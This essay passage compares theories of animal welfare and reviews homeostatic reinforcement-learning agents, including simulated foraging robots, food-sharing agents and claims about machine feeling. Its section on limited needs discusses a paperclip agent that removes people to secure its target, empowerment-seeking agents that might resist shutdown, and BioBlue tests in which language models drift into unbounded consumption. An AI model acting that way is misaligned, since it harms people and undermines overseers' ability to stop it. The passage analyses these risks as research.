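This calculation can also miss the benefit of being fit. A fit person and an unfit person resting in armchairs may have the same temperature, blood sugar and oxygen level, and so the same drive, but the fit person copes better when they have to run for a bus or recover from pneumonia. The theory therefore has to count the body's ability to deal with demands as well as its present state, which requires information about the demands the person is likely to face.

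A caged animal raises the opposite difficulty, because the cage removes most demands on its body. Lott considers a wolf in a zoo that gets healthy food without the danger of hunting. All its bodily variables may stay within their limits, perhaps more reliably than in the forest. Lott agrees that the food benefits the wolf, since its organs need it, but thinks being unable to hunt makes the wolf worse off. He makes a similar point about a woman whom an evil regime imprisons in isolation for refusing to cooperate. She has acted admirably and might stay healthy, but she can't talk to friends, read or go outside.

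The stability theorist can reply that animals in bare cages are often under stress, so their bodies are less stable than they look. That reply works for stressed animals, but if we found a caged wolf whose stress hormones were normal too, the theorist would have to say that nothing was missing. An allostatic theorist could add that the wolf is losing strength and skill, but on that theory the loss matters only if the wolf will someday need them. Fitness is an even worse measure here. A mouse that a laboratory keeps for breeding may raise more young than a wild mouse, but that doesn't show that the cage is good for it.

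Pleasure and desire theorists can explain more directly why a caged wolf is badly off, because it may be bored or want to get out. They disagree with Foot about a wolf bred to be perfectly content lying in a cage all day. Foot holds that this wolf is still missing part of a wolf's life, whereas the pleasure theory implies that it is doing well. Most of us would be uneasy about breeding such an animal, but our unease may be about what the breeders did rather than how the wolf's life is going for it.

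### What each theory needs to produce a number

Utility, as economists use the term, measures an organism's welfare only if the organism has preferences that are informed and its own. Nanci prefers going outside, so going outside has higher utility for her even if a car is about to come round the corner. With a person, we can at least ask what they would choose if they knew the facts. For example, a diner who learned what salt was doing to their arteries might choose an apple over chips.

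It is less clear what an informed preference would be for a cat like Nanci. A cat that understood traffic and the life cycle of fleas would be so different from her that we might learn little from its preferences about what is good for her. Information also does not solve every problem with human preferences. Someone who stopped wanting a better job because they couldn't get one may already know all the facts about both jobs.

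Plants have no preferences, so numbers assigned to a plant's "choices" between growing roots and growing leaves would only describe its growth. Outcomes for a plant can still be ranked by fitness. Suppose that in a drought a plant can either put everything into its seeds and die, leaving 3 surviving offspring on average, or hold back, leaving 1 now and keeping an even chance of living to produce 2 more. Its reproductive value is 3 if it puts everything into its seeds and $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ if it holds back, so the first option ranks higher. If we can sensibly call that option a sacrifice, the plant's fitness is not the same as its welfare.

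To get a number from the pleasure theory, we would need to place an itch, the taste of sugar and an afternoon of loneliness on one scale, with a zero between pleasant and unpleasant. We would also need a rule for adding up feelings over time. Berridge's work with rats suggests that this may be difficult even for taste, because the rats' pleasure and disgust reactions did not change together. For the desire theory, we would need informed and consistent preferences about whole lives, and a way to decide which ones count when they change. Even then, we couldn't compare two animals' utilities without further assumptions.

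The flourishing theory provides many standards but no way to combine them. One fox has three legs and raises a litter, while another has four legs and raises none. We can use Foot's method to say how each fox is defective, but not which is doing better overall, because a description of how foxes live doesn't include how much raising cubs makes up for a missing leg.

A function theorist could weight each function by how much it contributes to fitness. The total would then be reproductive value, and the plant in the drought would again do best by dying. Weighting functions by their contribution to survival would avoid this, but the salmon would then do best by never spawning. Moosavi's argument can't be used to choose between these weightings, because it includes no account of what an organism's interests consist of.

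Varner's theory needs an additional exchange rate between biological interests and desires, because an animal with feelings has both. For Nanci, we would have to know how much risk of fleas and accidents an hour outdoors is worth. We can't work this out from her evolutionary history, which leaves out how much she wants to go, or from her scratching at the door, because she doesn't know about the danger from cars.

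## Artificial agents given needs to regulate

The builder of an artificial agent chooses its needs, their setpoints and how much each one counts against the others, whereas Nanci's owner can only guess how much risk an hour outdoors is worth to her. Artificial agents are therefore useful for finding out what behaviour a given set of needs will produce, but not for finding out which needs or weights are right for an animal.

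The ancestor of these agents is the homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s. Each of its four units had a magnetic needle whose position affected the electric currents that moved the other needles. If a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch kept changing its unit's settings at random until the needles settled within their limits. The machine could recover in this way even after someone reversed one of its connections. It kept no record of what had worked before, so it started a new search after each disturbance.

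Ashby's homeostat regulated four variables without adding them up. This fits the lesson Heylighen takes from Ashby's later work, that reaching a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits rather than maximising one number. Most of today's artificial agents with needs to regulate instead add those needs into a single total.

### A body that drifts

In Keramati and Gutkin's original theory, the body changed only when something happened to it, so an agent that reached its setpoint could stay there forever. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) let the body drift on its own and time run continuously instead of in steps. Their agent moves around a flat, closed world with four resources at fixed places. Its muscles tire as it moves, and it gets sleepier the longer it stays awake. Past one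 level of muscle fatigue it can't run, past a higher level it can't walk, and past a certain level of sleepiness it can only sleep.

The agent starts knowing how far each variable is from its setpoint, but not what its actions do. It trains one neural network to predict how its body and surroundings will change after each action, and another to estimate $J$, the discounted total of its future drive, from any state. It usually picks the action that looks best by these two estimates, and occasionally picks at random. Minimising $J$ amounts to maximising reward, as in the version with steps.

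After training, Laurencon and colleagues mapped $J$ across the simulated world for an agent that lacked one resource and had enough of everything else. $J$ was lower near the place that supplied the missing resource, so the agent had learned where to go for each need. The maps don't show how well or how long the agent lived. Laurencon and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and do not compare their agent with any other.

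They also left out the priority weights that Konidaris and Barto gave each drive, arguing that an agent can learn for itself which resources are hard to get. An agent can learn how hard water is to find, but this is separate from how much harm a lack of water does. Without weights, the agent treats a one-unit deficit as equally bad for every drive.

### Learning to walk in order to eat

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, gave their agent a more demanding body, a simulated four-legged robot in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue balls of food. The robot has a red and a blue nutrient level, each with a setpoint of 0. Both levels fall by 0.00015 at every time step (a twentieth of a second), and eating a ball raises the matching level by 0.1. One ball therefore offsets a little over half a minute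 of decline. The agent dies if either level goes above 1 or below −1, so an agent that starts at its setpoints and never eats survives for about five and a half minutes.

At each step, a neural network receives 69 numbers. Of these, 27 describe the robot's posture and movement, 40 describe how close the nearest balls are in each direction, and two give the nutrient levels. The network then outputs a force for each of eight joints. It has to learn to walk without instructions, and training took up to 150 million steps, or nearly three months of simulated time.

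In their review of the theory, Yoshida and colleagues describe walking in such agents as a side effect of regulation, since a hungry body has to move to get food. That is mostly true here, but the reward also included small penalties for tilting away from upright and for using force, so the network was not trained on the two needs alone.

The reward included no separate penalty for death, but this hardly matters in this arena because an agent can die only when its drive is already high. The arena contains no danger like a predator, which can kill even a well-fed animal.

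Yoshida and colleagues wanted to know whether the trained robots would eat like animals. Nutritional biologists study what animals do when they can't get a balanced diet. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of red and 10 of blue, but its only food is four parts red to one part blue. It can't get both amounts right. Biologists have described three ways in which animals compromise, all of them seen in locusts:

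| Rule | When the animal stops eating | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | When its total intake is as near as possible to the target | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Equal distance | When the excess of red equals the shortage of blue | 16 | 4 |
| No interaction | When it has enough blue, however much red that takes | 40 | 10 |

The robots produced all three patterns with the same reward but different bodies. In the first body, the two nutrients were independent and both mattered, and the robots came close to the closest-distance rule. In the second, an excess of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other, unit for unit, so only the total mattered. The equal-distance rule is to eat 20 units in total. In the third, the red level never changed, so the robots had no need for red and ate until they had enough blue.

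The patterns follow almost directly from how the bodies work, so the match with locusts is weaker evidence than it might seem. The simulation does show that a learner which has to discover walking, steering and eating for itself can still end up close to the predicted diet. (The averages include only robots that survived the whole test.)

When the food was mostly red, robots with the first kind of body took in more red than the rule predicts. Yoshida and colleagues think that these robots were short of blue and kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do in training, even though every ball in the test contained the same mostly red mixture. A ball's colour no longer predicted what it would do for the body, much as sweetness doesn't predict nourishment when it comes from saccharin.

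Yoshida and colleagues also returned to the first body and changed the weights in the drive, making blue count 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as much as red. The robots' diets moved steadily towards the no-interaction rule. With a weight of 16, the best compromise in the example above is 25 units of red and 6.25 of blue. But a robot whose drive gives little weight to red can still die of too much red. With some foods, so few robots survived that the researchers left the results out.

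An economist could estimate how much each nutrient counts for these robots by watching them eat. The estimate would predict their diets, but it wouldn't show whether red was harmless or the modeller had given a dangerous excess too little weight.

### One learner or several

The four-legged robot learns from one reward, the change in its total drive. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared this design with an agent that has a separate learner for each need. Each learner's reward depended only on its own variable. The agent added up the values that its learners gave to each action and took the action with the highest total.

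The agents with separate learners coped better when the world changed and kept their needs in better balance as the number of needs grew. They also explored more, without being programmed to. When one need became pressing, its learner led the agent to a different part of the world, where the other learners could learn something new. A single learner needed added random actions to make it explore.

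A single learner with unlimited time and experience could do at least as well, so the advantage comes from how the agent learns, not from a limit on what a single reward can express. The separate learners also needed a common scale. Suppose the food learner values going left at 5, going right at 0 and going straight on at 3, while the water learner gives 0, 5 and 3. The agent goes straight on because that has the highest total, 6, but adding the values assumes that a point from one learner is worth the same as a point from the other. Doubling the water learner's numbers would send the agent right. As in the reward bases model, the needs can stay separate until the agent has to act, but someone has to decide how much each one counts before it can choose an action.

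### When one agent feeds another

An agent can weigh another agent's needs as well as its own. Two capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one can reach it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, built a very simple version of this situation. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat or pass food to the other agent, the Partner, at each step. The Partner can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent eats. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

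The Possessor learned under four conditions. In one, it knew and cared only about its own energy. In another, it could also see the Partner's energy. In a third, it couldn't see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counted as part of its own:

$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}.$$

In the fourth condition, it could see the Partner's energy and half of the Partner's drive counted too.

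Seeing the Partner's need made no useful difference by itself. The Possessor rarely passed food, and the episodes stayed short. When the Partner's drive counted toward the Possessor's reward, the Possessor fed it and both survived much longer. The Possessor then passed food mainly when the Partner was low on energy, provided it could see the Partner's energy level. Otherwise it passed food often, with little regard to the Partner's need.

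This follows from how Yoshida and Man set the drives. The drive at low energy is 2.94 higher than at high energy, so feeding a hungry Partner brings the Possessor a reward of about 1.47. Passing the food instead of eating it carries a 10 per cent chance that the Possessor's own energy will drop, which lowers its expected reward by 0.29. Looking one step ahead, the Possessor should help whenever it gives the Partner's drive a weight above about 0.1. If both are hungry, it should eat first. The experimenters chose this weight, which is another exchange rate, this time between two bodies.

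The selfish Possessor does not learn to feed the Partner, even though the episode ends for both agents if the Partner starves. Its reward is based on drive and includes nothing for staying alive, so a well-fed Possessor loses almost nothing when the episode ends. With a large enough bonus for surviving, it might well have learned to feed the Partner out of self-interest. The result shows that seeing another's need is not enough for an agent that has no stake in the other's survival, but it doesn't show that coupling the drives is the only way to create such a stake.

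They found the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. In the other, both agents could move freely, but an agent that became too weak or had an accident could not move until the other fed it.

A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, addressed the objection that real animals can't read each other's energy levels. Each agent had an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both agents. The Possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then used the same method to estimate the Partner's. In the row of five squares, episodes lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor used this estimate only as an observation, which is roughly how long an unfed Partner takes to starve from its setpoint. Episodes lasted 2,147 steps on average when the Possessor counted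 the estimated need as partly its own, and 2,625 or 2,812 when it did both, depending on the form in which it observed the Partner.

Counting the Partner's need helped even when the Possessor had never learned to read expressions and decoded them at random. Episodes then averaged 1,628 steps, though results varied widely between runs. Perhaps even a badly scrambled signal carried some information about the Partner's energy, since it still changed as the Partner grew hungrier. The benefit did not appear in the simpler world, where energy was only high or low.

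### A general design

Each of these simulations covers one aspect of regulation. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a design that combines several. A homeostatic part keeps internal variables, such as battery charge, motor temperature or the system's uncertainty, within a preferred range. An allostatic part predicts threats to those variables and changes the agent's behavior before they arrive, which Candia-Rivera compares to a gut feeling. An enactive part makes the agent explore, partly to learn how its body responds to its actions.

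Candia-Rivera sets four testable requirements for a machine to be interoceptive in this sense. It must estimate its own internal state, keep that state within bounds when something disturbs it, change how it learns or decides as its uncertainty changes, and adjust its goals when its internal state goes wrong. Displaying the battery level is not enough. None of these requirements involves feeling anything, and Candia-Rivera claims only that such machines would behave more robustly.

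The framework has some advantages over the formula for drive. It uses ranges, as Cannon did, and it can penalise overheating more heavily than cooling. It has the same trouble with weights, however. In the simplest version, the agent's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of its internal deviations and $\lambda$ sets how much they matter. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at the task then can't make up for a serious internal breakdown. With a fixed $\lambda$ and a limited cost, it can. If $\lambda$ is 2, an agent will accept a cost of 3 to earn a task reward of 7.

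The full design is meant to prevent this by giving priority to safety near the limits and to curiosity when the body is safe. But the rule Candia-Rivera gives for choosing an action is again a weighted sum, with weights that shift with the agent's condition. Safety is guaranteed priority only if the other two weights fall to zero in time. The framework is a plan for building agents, and its value depends on how those agents perform. It also leaves open whether an agent in a worsening state should become more cautious or search more widely, a question that experiments on hungry animals have not settled.

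### Do limited needs make limited agents?

A thirsty animal stops drinking when it has had enough. Some researchers hope that artificial agents with needs of this kind would be safer than agents that try to maximise something. Heylighen retells the standard illustration of the danger, Nick Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence, which makes as many paperclips as possible and eventually turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would have no reason to make more.

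It might still have a use for almost everything else. Suppose its drive is the square of the difference between the number of paperclips, $x$, and the target, $x^*$. If the number is uncertain, the drive it should expect is

$$E\big[(x-x^*)^2\big] = \big(E[x]-x^*\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(x).$$

Once the average is on target, the first term is zero, but the agent can keep reducing the second, the variance. It can count the paperclips again, build a stronger safe and remove anyone who might take one. Suppose the variance is 4 and each precaution halves it. The precautions then reduce it by 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. The agent stops after three if each precaution carries a penalty of 0.3, but never stops if there is no penalty. Harm to other people affects its choices only if that harm is part of its drive.

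Bostrom made the same point in 2014 about an agent told to make exactly a million paperclips, which could never be completely sure that it had done so. Replacing the setpoint with a range doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can still try to become more certain of staying within the range. Letting the agent stop at, say, 95 per cent certainty would help, as would penalising it for every change it makes to the world, but these rules would have to be added to the need.

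Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, reach a similar conclusion from the other direction and mostly welcome it. They argue that an agent that has to keep itself going in an unpredictable world should seek "empowerment", meaning as much influence as possible over its future states. An agent that needs only a limited amount of energy would then seek control without limit. They think seeking empowerment would lead the agent to understand the world and to be careful about anything it can't undo, but they admit that it might also resist being shut down.

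The four-legged robots don't overeat when they have a balanced diet, which is some evidence that limited needs produce limited consumption. But they had no way to hoard food or lock the arena, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents with more power.

In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested the simpler question of whether language models can stick to a limited goal described to them. At each step, a model read the current level and target of one or more variables and decided how much to consume. The models often did well for a while, but in some runs they then began to consume more and more regardless of the target, or attended to one objective and neglected the other, and they rarely recovered. These were models from early 2025, and current ones may do better. The tests also don't show how an agent trained on a drive-based reward would behave, because these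 models had no such reward. The results do show that a model can understand a limited goal at the start and later stop pursuing it.

### Whose needs are they?

Calling a variable "energy" doesn't make it matter to the agent. Heylighen argues that nothing matters to today's AI systems in the way food matters to an animal. He thinks all value begins with self-production, and a language model doesn't produce its own parts. If the power failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. Data centre staff maintain the electricity supply, which plays no part in the model's decisions. He says such a system has preferences that it picked up from people, but no values of its own and nothing to feel good or bad about.

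This argument applies only partly to the four-legged robot, because its nutrient levels do affect everything it does. But the program doesn't depend on those levels to keep running. When the robot "starves", the simulator starts a new episode with the same network, which continues to learn, partly from the episode that just ended.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, uses a different test, under which an internal variable gives an agent a stake when the agent monitors it, it shapes what the agent does, and it limits what the agent can do next whether or not the agent takes any notice. The agent doesn't need a body like an animal's. A language model can ignore or contradict a sentence saying that its battery is low, but a robot with a flat battery has to stop. Zare accepts evidence that language models contain representations of emotions which change their behaviour, but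 thinks that these alone give a model no stake in anything.

The simulated robot comes fairly close to having a stake by this test, since no output of its network can cancel the effects of running out of nutrients. It does not by Heylighen's test. The tests differ partly over whether the agent is the creature in the arena, which can die, or the program that controls it, which can't, at least not in that way.

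### From uncertainty to feeling

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, go further than Zare and argue that an agent of the right kind may feel. Their agent lives in a simple virtual world and has three competing needs. It has no direct access to its simulated body, so it infers from limited signals which need is most pressing and what might satisfy it, and keeps adjusting its confidence in both conclusions. They think feeling serves the same purpose in animals. Breathing is usually automatic and unnoticed, but an animal in a burning building feels that it is suffocating, because its automatic responses no longer work and it has to find out what will.

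They also argue that an agent can't track its needs with a single total. An animal in that fire might be at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it tracked only the total, 16 out of 20, it could lower that total by moving away from the flames and then die from lack of oxygen. They conclude that each need must have its own quality, and suggest that this is why heat and breathlessness feel different. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that the agent must choose between plans by a single number, its expected free energy. So their argument shows that the agent must keep separate records of its needs, but not that those records have to be felt.

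At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers who study animal and artificial consciousness voted informally on the most convincing test of whether an agent feels. They chose one in which an animal learns to prefer a place where it received a drug, such as cocaine, that gives pleasure but meets no bodily need. Zebrafish pass this test. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass too if signals that used to come before relief started to appear in a place that offered none, but they do not claim to have observed this.

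They don't think passing would prove much in any case, because an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor could pass too. They judge the agent by its mechanism instead. The agent has a point of view, since it has to infer its own condition and can get it wrong, and it is uncertain about needs on which its survival depends.

The argument is weakest where it moves from having a point of view in this sense to feeling anything. A program that forecasts the weather also works from limited signals and assigns different levels of confidence to its conclusions. Duriez and colleagues' simulated rats acted on a mistaken estimate of what lithium would do for their bodies, and nobody has suggested that they enjoyed its taste. Solms and colleagues can answer that, unlike their agent, neither program ranks several needs of its own and acts to become more certain of meeting them. That is a real difference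 in how the systems work, but whether it separates systems that feel from those that don't is still in dispute, and the agent's behaviour can't settle it.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that carrying out the right computations isn't enough. Solms and colleagues quote him as granting that physical robots which need energy and must maintain their structure could have a real, non-biological form of homeostasis, though not self-production. They take this as support for their project, but their agent's body is simulated, so the concession doesn't apply to it. Someone who agrees with Seth will say that simulating hunger doesn't make anything hungry, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Solms and colleagues would reply that feeling is more like calculation than like rain, because a program that correctly simulates a calculation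 has done the calculation.

### Vulnerability and care

Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Antonio Damasio, are more interested in making machines care than in proving that they can feel. They want to build agents whose sensors, limbs and even decision-making can wear out or suffer damage, and which can reach a state from which they can't recover. Such an agent would have to look after itself. Over a long enough time, they argue, it would also learn to look after others, because it would depend on them and might come to treat a reliable partner almost as an extension of itself.

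Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the simulations of the Possessor and the Partner as evidence, but those simulations fit their argument badly. Both agents were vulnerable, and the death of one ended the episode for the other, yet the Possessor helped only after the experimenters had made the Partner's need part of the Possessor's own. Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly reply that a reward that puts no value on staying alive leaves out what they think matters. An agent that did value its survival might have fed the Partner, but only for as long as it needed the Partner, and we don't usually call that caring.

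They also cite an agent that gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a "pet" move around more. Its goal was to keep its future as varied as possible, not to be kind, and it helped when the pet's movements counted as part of that future. In both cases, the agent helped another because the other's condition had become part of what it was trying to improve. It remains to be shown how vulnerability alone would make an agent try to improve another's condition.

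It is also unclear whether people should want machines to have needs of their own. Zare points out that a machine trying to preserve itself can be dangerous, and that having something at stake doesn't give a machine good values. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous. None of the experiments tests which view is right, because an agent that can only eat, walk and pass food can't do much harm.

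Suppose engineers copied the network of the four-legged robot into a real machine, with battery charge and coolant in place of the red and blue nutrients. With a good enough simulator, the simulated and real robots could make the same choices, step by step. Heylighen would say that neither has any values of its own, because neither produces itself. Zare could say that both have something at stake, and Seth's concession would cover only the machine with the real battery. Solms and colleagues would want to know how each network infers its needs, and wouldn't care which robot had a metal body. Counting the balls the robots eat or the hours they survive can't decide between these views, because all of them are compatible with the same counts.
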